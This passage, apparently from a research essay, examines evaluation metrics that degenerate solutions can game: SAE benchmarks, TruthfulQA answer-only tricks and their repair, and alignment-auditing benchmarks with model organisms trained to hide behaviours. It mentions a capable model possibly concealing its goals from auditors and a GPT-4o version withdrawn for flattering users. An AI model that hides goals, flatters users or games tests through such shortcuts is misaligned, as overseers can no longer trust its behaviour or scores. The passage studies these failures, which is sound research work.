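| sae-probes, five features | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The first three metrics can't detect the shuffled decoder because they depend only on the encoder, so this result was predictable from their formulas. Their scores do drop for the random SAE, but not by much. In sparse probing, if guessing gives 0.5, the random SAE keeps (0.744 − 0.5)/(0.858 − 0.5), or about 68%, of the original's advantage over guessing. Chanin warns that someone who saw 0.744 without the comparison might think the SAE was weak but meaningful.

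These scores also show why the pipeline has to stay the same for every system. To save computing time, Chanin used fewer datasets for this table than the standard benchmark does. With the standard settings, the same original SAE scores 0.287 on SCR instead of 0.208. Comparing the random SAE with a published score would therefore have mixed the effect of breaking the SAE with that of changing the data.

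SCR and TPP both fall almost to zero on the two broken SAEs, as good metrics should. The evidence for TPP is weaker than Chanin suggests, because the original SAE's TPP score of 0.046 varied by about 0.029 between runs. Chanin still advises researchers to avoid both metrics, based on the other parts of the audit.

### What the perfect SAE scored

A positive control for SAEs requires data whose true features are known, so Chanin used artificial data from SynthSAEBench, which contains 16,384 features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs, each with room for 4,096 features, and built a perfect SAE by hand. The perfect SAE used the directions of the 4,096 most common true features, and each of its features fired exactly when the matching true feature did.

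With the usual setting of N = 10, this perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With N = 500, SAEs that recovered the true directions better tended to get lower SCR scores (rank correlation −0.64). For TPP with N = 10, the rank correlation between score and recovery was −0.03.

Chanin added a negative control by repeating the test with rare features that the SAEs had no room to learn. A good metric should correlate little with quality on these features, but TPP's correlation was 0.42, higher than for the features the SAEs were supposed to have learned.

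Sparse probing did much better. With 16 features, its correlation with recovery was between 0.49 and 0.87, depending on how Chanin built the tasks. But in the simplest tasks, nearly every trained SAE was more than 99% accurate, even though their recovery scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The metric therefore isn't much help in choosing among the better SAEs. RAVEL and auto-interpretability need real text or a real language model, so this test couldn't include them.

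The artificial data may differ from a language model's activations in ways that affect the result. When Chanin changed how often the features fired or how much their strengths varied, SCR's correlation with recovery ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Chanin tested each variation with only five trained SAEs and one run, so the individual numbers are rough. Still, a researcher who had used only the most favourable variation would have concluded that SCR was an excellent metric.

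### Noise and progress during training

Even a valid metric can be too noisy to compare two SAEs. Chanin scored one SAE five times with different random seeds and computed the standard deviation *s* of the scores. If two SAEs are equally good and a researcher scores each once, the difference has a standard deviation of √2 times that of a single score. With five runs to estimate the noise, the factor for 95% confidence is 2.776, so a difference is reliable only if it exceeds

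2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s.

| Metric | Average score | *s* | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

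For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself. On sparse probing, the trained SAE beat the one with a frozen decoder by 0.029, which is too little to be reliable from one run of each. However, Korznikov and colleagues trained three of each, and averaging several runs lowers the threshold. The thresholds also vary between SAEs by up to a factor of two, so Chanin recommends recalculating them when precision matters.

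Another check was to score SAEs repeatedly during training. All the metrics should improve if training makes an SAE better, but TPP fell in all four SAEs tested whenever N was 50 or more, and SCR fell in two of the four even at N = 10. A researcher relying on these scores would have preferred an SAE that had barely begun training.

The last comparison is closest to what researchers usually do with such metrics. Chanin trained four versions of one SAE design that differed in a single setting, with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 scores distinguished the versions better than chance. Four of the seven measured reconstruction, two came from sae-probes, and one came from RAVEL. On several of the other scores, including sparse probing with one feature, a different version scored best for each seed.

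A metric can be consistent and still measure the wrong property, so Chanin tested noise separately from agreement with the known features. The reconstruction scores were the steadiest of all, but Korznikov and colleagues had found SAEs that reconstructed two thirds of the variance with almost none of the true features.

Most of the audit's compute went to scoring the SAEs throughout training, which took 500 to 650 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip. Repeating all six metrics five times on four published SAEs took about 40 hours, plus about $30 for calls to a commercial language model. The tests on artificial data took about 60 hours, plus less than 20 to train the SAEs. A researcher who doesn't have enough compute for the whole audit can still run the tests with the broken SAEs, the perfect one and a few extra seeds.

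## What should follow when a metric fails?

When a degenerate solution scores well, a researcher can repair the metric, subtract that solution's score from the others, narrow the claim or drop the metric. The choice depends mostly on where the undeserved points come from and what the metric still measures without them.

### Four responses

Repairing a metric makes sense when the researcher knows why the degenerate solution scores well and can remove that advantage while still measuring what the metric was meant to measure. For example, Aegis is a benchmark in which a language model judge must name the faulty agents in a group of AI agents. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that blaming every agent earned an F1 score of 49.2%, compared with 50.0% for GPT-4.1. F1 gives partial credit to an answer that includes both faulty and innocent agents. When only answers that named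 exactly the right set counted, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%. The repair needed only a new formula, applied to the same data and answers.

Subtracting the degenerate score works when the real score is that score plus something extra. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) gave language models the four options for each item in a law exam but hid the questions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, above the 25% expected from guessing. But it chose option A for 92% of the items, and A is correct more often than the other options. That preference alone would score 28.7%, so subtracting it leaves only 0.5 percentage points.

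The difference between two solutions' scores can mislead when they succeed on different examples. In AFTraj, another benchmark that Xu and Gao examined, the task is to find the first faulty step in an agent's work. Xu and Gao trained a classifier that receives the words of only one step at a time, so it can't compare a step with the others. The classifier and GPT-4.1 each found the faulty step in 82 of 163 failures, so the difference between their scores is zero, but they had only 36 successes in common. GPT-4.1 was right on 46 of the 81 failures that the classifier got wrong, or 56.8%. Xu and Gao call this percentage residual accuracy and recommend reporting it.

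A researcher can narrow the claim when the metric works for some cases. On AFTraj, GPT-4.1 did better than the classifier on failures that agents had caused themselves (54.5% against 20.0%), but worse on errors that researchers had inserted (48.1% against 65.7%). Those two results are more informative than the tie. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) narrows the scoring on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, to failures with a decisive step that someone can verify by replaying the run. For the other failures, the labelled step is a convention, and a rule that looks only at a step's position can exploit it. Such rules did little better than guessing on the verified failures, but this result applies to only 11.1% of the benchmark's failures.

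Dropping the metric is justified when its scores have no stable relation to the target property even among real methods, which is largely why Chanin advised against two of the SAE metrics. It is also justified when a better measurement takes about the same resources.

### TruthfulQA with the question hidden

TruthfulQA, a 2021 benchmark, has prompted several of these responses. It tests whether language models repeat common falsehoods by asking questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, on subjects such as health and law. Models originally answered in their own words, but there is also a multiple-choice form with one true answer and several false ones.

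In January 2025 Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja published two tricks for finding the true answers in TruthfulQA without seeing the questions. *Gaming TruthfulQA*, which Turner published as TurnTrout (2025), advised people to stop using the form of the benchmark on which the tricks worked.

The first trick is to eliminate any option that implies another. In a question about the song "Puff the Magic Dragon", one option was that the song is about smoking weed and another was that it is about smoking marijuana. If either were true, both would be, but only one option can be correct, so both must be wrong. The second trick is to pick the odd one out. In a question about what happens if you stare at your reflection in a lake, five options described something happening, such as falling in or drowning. The sixth, that nothing happens, was correct. Both tricks work because many of TruthfulQA's answers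 are paraphrases of each other, which helped with grading answers that models gave in their own words.

Turner and Kurzeja combined the tricks in a decision tree, which tries both and guesses among the smaller set of remaining options. On 256 questions it would score 79.6%, compared with 22.4% for random guessing. The 79.6% depends on Turner's judgement of which options each trick removes, and a reader, Alex Cloud, later pointed out a logical slip that may have made it slightly too high. When the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the tricks, the tree scored 66.6%. GPT-4, which was given the questions, scored 60% at its release.

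TruthfulQA's creators responded with a version that has two answers per question, one true and one false. They chose false answers that express the misconception and, where possible, resemble the true answer in length and format. Models' scores on the two versions agreed closely. Nearly all models scored higher on the two-answer version, whereas capable models should have scored higher on the original if they had been exploiting its extra options. The creators concluded that past results were probably valid, but recommended the new version because future models might use the tricks.

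The close agreement is reasonable evidence about how models rank. The argument from higher scores is weaker, because guessing earns 50% with two answers and only about 22% on the original form. A model that knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses the rest would score 70% with two answers and about 53% on the original. The tricks could raise the original score by as much as 16 points, and the two-answer form would still look easier.

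### Six surface cues

The two-answer version removed both tricks but not every shortcut. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model on the answers to half of the questions, without the questions. It picked the true answer 83% of the time on the other half. But this model isn't clearly a degenerate solution, because TruthfulQA is supposed to test, in part, whether a model knows which claims are false. A language model may know that people don't grow watermelons in their stomachs, and it can reject that answer without seeing the question.

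In September 2026 Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, built a classifier that certainly has no such knowledge. It receives six numbers for each answer:

- whether the answer opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- how much it hedges
- its length in words
- the average length of its words
- how varied its vocabulary is

A logistic regression on these numbers correctly classified 68.9% of the answers as true or false, with an AUROC of 0.715. Negation matters most; the word "nothing", for example, appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly natural, because the right response to a question about a misconception is often "no". Still, a model could earn points by preferring negative answers even if it didn't know the facts.

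Namjoo and colleagues repaired the benchmark with an algorithm called Audit-Prune, which removes the pairs of answers that contribute most to the problem. Each pair gets the score

b = Σ |βₖ| × |Δₖ|,

where βₖ is the weight the classifier gives to cue *k*, and Δₖ is the difference between the true and false answers on that cue, in standard deviations. The sum includes only cues on which the pair differs in the same direction as the dataset as a whole. Suppose the weights are 0.8 for negations and 0.2 for length, and true answers tend to have more negations and more words. A pair whose true answer has 1.5 standard deviations more negations but is shorter than the false one scores 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. Its length goes against the trend and adds nothing.

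The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Remove the pair with the highest score.
2. Refit the classifier and recompute all the scores.
3. Repeat until the classifier's AUROC is no higher than 0.53.
4. Go back through the removed pairs and restore any that don't push the AUROC above 0.53.

It kept 476 of the 790 pairs, including 89 that it had removed and then restored. Refitting was essential, since the AUROC never fell below 0.583 when the researchers computed the scores only once and removed pairs in that order.

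| Version | What the solver uses | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original multiple choice | The two tricks, in theory | 79.6% | 22.4% |
| Original multiple choice | The two tricks, applied by Gemini | 66.6% | 22.4% |
| Two answers, 790 pairs | A trained language model | 83% | 50% |
| Two answers, 790 pairs | Six surface cues | 68.9% | 50% |
| Two answers, 476 pairs | Six surface cues | 52.2% | 50% |

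The AUROC on the pruned set is 0.528 (95% confidence interval 0.503 to 0.557), so a slight leak remains. The algorithm kept removing pairs until it reached the target, so this number is not an independent test of the repair.

Namjoo and colleagues ran a better test with 131 new questions in which they reversed the cues, putting the negations and hedging in the false answers. They trained classifiers on the activations of nine language models, using either the full or the pruned TruthfulQA. For five of the nine models, the classifier did significantly better on the new questions after training on the pruned version. With Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy rose from 26.7% to 45.0%, so the classifier relied less on the cues but still did no better than guessing.

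The repair also changed what the benchmark covers. It kept 78 of 100 questions in the general misconceptions category, but only 6 of 22 about superstitions and 1 of 10 about politics. The true answer to a question about a superstition is often that nothing happens, which probably explains why so many of those questions were removed. A score on the pruned version therefore provides less evidence about superstitions, one of the subjects people most often repeat falsehoods about.

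### Did the flaw distort comparisons?

A leak can inflate every model's score without changing which model is best. To check the ranking, Namjoo and colleagues tested 14 open models on both the full and the pruned version. The Spearman rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.915. For *n* models this is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)),

where *d* is the number of places by which a model moves. With 14 models, a correlation of 0.915 means that the squares of the moves add up to about 39, so a typical model moved by one or two places.

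Removing any 314 pairs would change the ranking somewhat. Namjoo and colleagues therefore drew 50 random subsets of 476 pairs, whose rankings had an average correlation of 0.961 with the full benchmark's ranking. Eight per cent of these subsets agreed with the full benchmark less well than the pruned version did. So there is no good evidence that the surface cues had seriously distorted the ranking of these 14 models.

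The comparison isn't very sensitive, though, because the two rankings share 476 pairs, which pushes the correlation up. Comparing the ranking on the 476 kept pairs with the ranking on the 314 removed ones would be a stricter test. The models also ranged in size from the tiny distilgpt2 to one with 14 billion parameters, and a leak could more easily reverse the order of two models of similar ability. A rank correlation also can't show how much of any model's score came from the cues.

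A harmless flaw can also become serious once someone trains on the benchmark. Xu and Gao found an example in records of an agent called ALFAgent. Researchers had inserted one error into each record, which unintentionally made the agent's written reasoning stop at that step in 310 of 311 records. Judges not trained on this data mostly ignored the cue, and GPT-4.1 scored only 58.8%. Four judges fine-tuned on the labels scored 99.7% to 100%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the fine-tuned judges lost 31 to 99 points, while the untrained ones lost at most 9.

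### Unknown shortcuts survive a repair

Audit-Prune removes pairs according to six chosen cues. Namjoo and colleagues state that the low AUROC bounds only the leakage that those cues can detect from the answers alone. Accounting for another cue requires repeating the process.

Ovcharov tested how well such a repair works against a solver that was not used to make it, using 11,990 questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the options without the question, in eight random orders, and rejected every item it answered correctly at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku scored 20.4%, which is below chance. But GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% on the same items, also with the question hidden.

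GPT-5.6 may have recognised which option was real law. In one item, the correct option allowed a child to carry out "minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one replaced "minor" with "various". A person who knows the legal code could make the same choice. The high score is therefore strong evidence that the exam doesn't require a model to answer the question, but weaker evidence that a model can pass without legal knowledge. Ovcharov also tried rewriting the wrong options, which lowered the blind score to 16.8%. That is so far below chance that a solver could raise its score by avoiding the options that looked right.

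A repair can even make another shortcut more effective. GoldenSwag is a corrected subset of HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark. The correction lowered the scores that models with no special training could get without seeing the question. But when Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the options alone, it reached 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

Hiding the question also can't reveal a shortcut that needs both the question and the answer. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrates this with a dataset of sentence pairs. The researchers put a code word in each sentence, chosen so that neither word alone identified the label but the two together always did. On an extreme version of the dataset, a classifier that saw only one sentence could do no better than chance, while one that saw both could label every pair correctly using only the code words.

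Chandak and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop repairing multiple-choice tests and switch to answer matching, in which the model answers in its own words and another language model checks the answer against a reference. On a set of mathematics problems, they compared both methods with a reliable automatic check, using a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Multiple choice scored 0.26, while answer matching scored 0.97 even with a small model as the grader. Answer matching removes every shortcut that depends on the options, but it is a new metric and may have degenerate solutions of its own. A language model used as a grader can also be fooled, as happened when the self-praising summary beat human-written ones.

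### Should alignment auditing have a number to improve?

Researchers could at least agree on which TruthfulQA answers were true. Alignment auditing, the search for hidden or unintended goals and behaviour in an AI system, has no agreed list of correct answers for real models. Sam Marks of Anthropic nevertheless argues in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025) that the field needs a shared measure of progress. People who design network architectures measure how well a new design predicts text after efficient training. This measure is imperfect, but they broadly agree that improving it is progress.

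Marks argues that without such a number, newcomers don't know what to work on and nobody can tell which lines of research deserve more effort. The field then depends on the judgement of a few prominent people, who disagree with each other and may be wrong. Marks proposes giving an AI agent different auditing tools and measuring how much each one helps it find problems that researchers have planted in other models.

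Richard Ngo replied that "bad metrics are worse than no metrics", because they lead people astray. He argues that major scientific advances often change which questions people ask, so nobody can specify in advance what those advances should solve. Physicists after Galileo, for example, wouldn't have known which number to improve to make progress. He adds that researchers already get plenty of feedback by checking their theories against reality, and that newcomers should learn to understand misalignment instead of optimising someone else's proxy. On this view, the uncertainty that Marks wants to remove accurately reflects how little the field understands.

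Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, but defended this one because a good way to show that an insight is real is to solve a problem that others can't, and auditing games provide such problems. Another participant in the discussion of *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* added that feedback from reality helps less when results are hard to verify. If only a few experts can judge the work, a test that others can repeat makes the field less dependent on their judgment.

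Other researchers focused on the planted problems. Fabien Roger, who had compared CCS with untrained probes, thought building good model organisms was the hardest and most important part. Ryan Greenblatt worried that these models would differ too much from the most dangerous kinds of misalignment. One commenter would hesitate to call a new model aligned even if the audit had found every planted problem, because a capable model might hide its goals where auditors can't see them.

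### What a degenerate auditor could show

Marks and others have since built much of what the post called for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, using four training recipes for each of 14 hidden behaviours. An investigating agent questions a model and submits ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeds if a classifier judges any of the guesses correct. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. With that tool, a helper model writes many openings, and the target model continues them as plain text instead of as a conversation.

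How much a tool helped depended heavily on how the target had been trained. On one group of models trained with documents describing their behaviour, tools that use the network's internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more thoroughly not to confess, the same tools were slightly worse than chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark with only one training recipe could create false confidence in tools that fail on harder targets.

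Training can also damage a model organism in ways that affect the results. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 published models that hide a decision rule, using a method that better preserved the models' general abilities. In the models whose abilities recovered most, a tool that translates activations into likely words also became better at revealing the rule. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a tool can score badly because the test model is damaged.

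Degenerate solutions could test such a metric directly. The simplest is an auditor that never questions the model and submits the same ten guesses every time. If it chose them from the list of 14 behaviours, it would succeed on 10/14 (71%) of the models, more than the best real tool achieved. The investigating agent doesn't see that list, so such guessing doesn't explain the agent's results. But someone who has seen the list could accidentally build hints into a tool, a risk Marks also describes.

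A null model would have no planted behaviour, so a good auditor should find none. But a score that checks only whether one of ten guesses is right doesn't penalise false alarms, which do occur. When Sheshadri and colleagues pushed models' activations towards honesty, the models often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, and the auditing agent followed false leads.

Tests like these can show that a particular auditing metric is bad. Marks and Ngo agree that a bad metric does harm, so such a result should matter to both. If the metric passed, Ngo could still reply that nobody had found the degenerate solution that would expose its flaw. The tests also can't show whether a shared metric would draw researchers away from ideas nobody has had yet, because that depends on what they would have done without it.

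They also cannot show whether success on planted problems carries over to natural ones. To check this, Marks suggests testing auditors on released models with known faults, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for flattering its users. An auditor that missed those faults would be inadequate, but one that found them all might still miss faults that no user has noticed.
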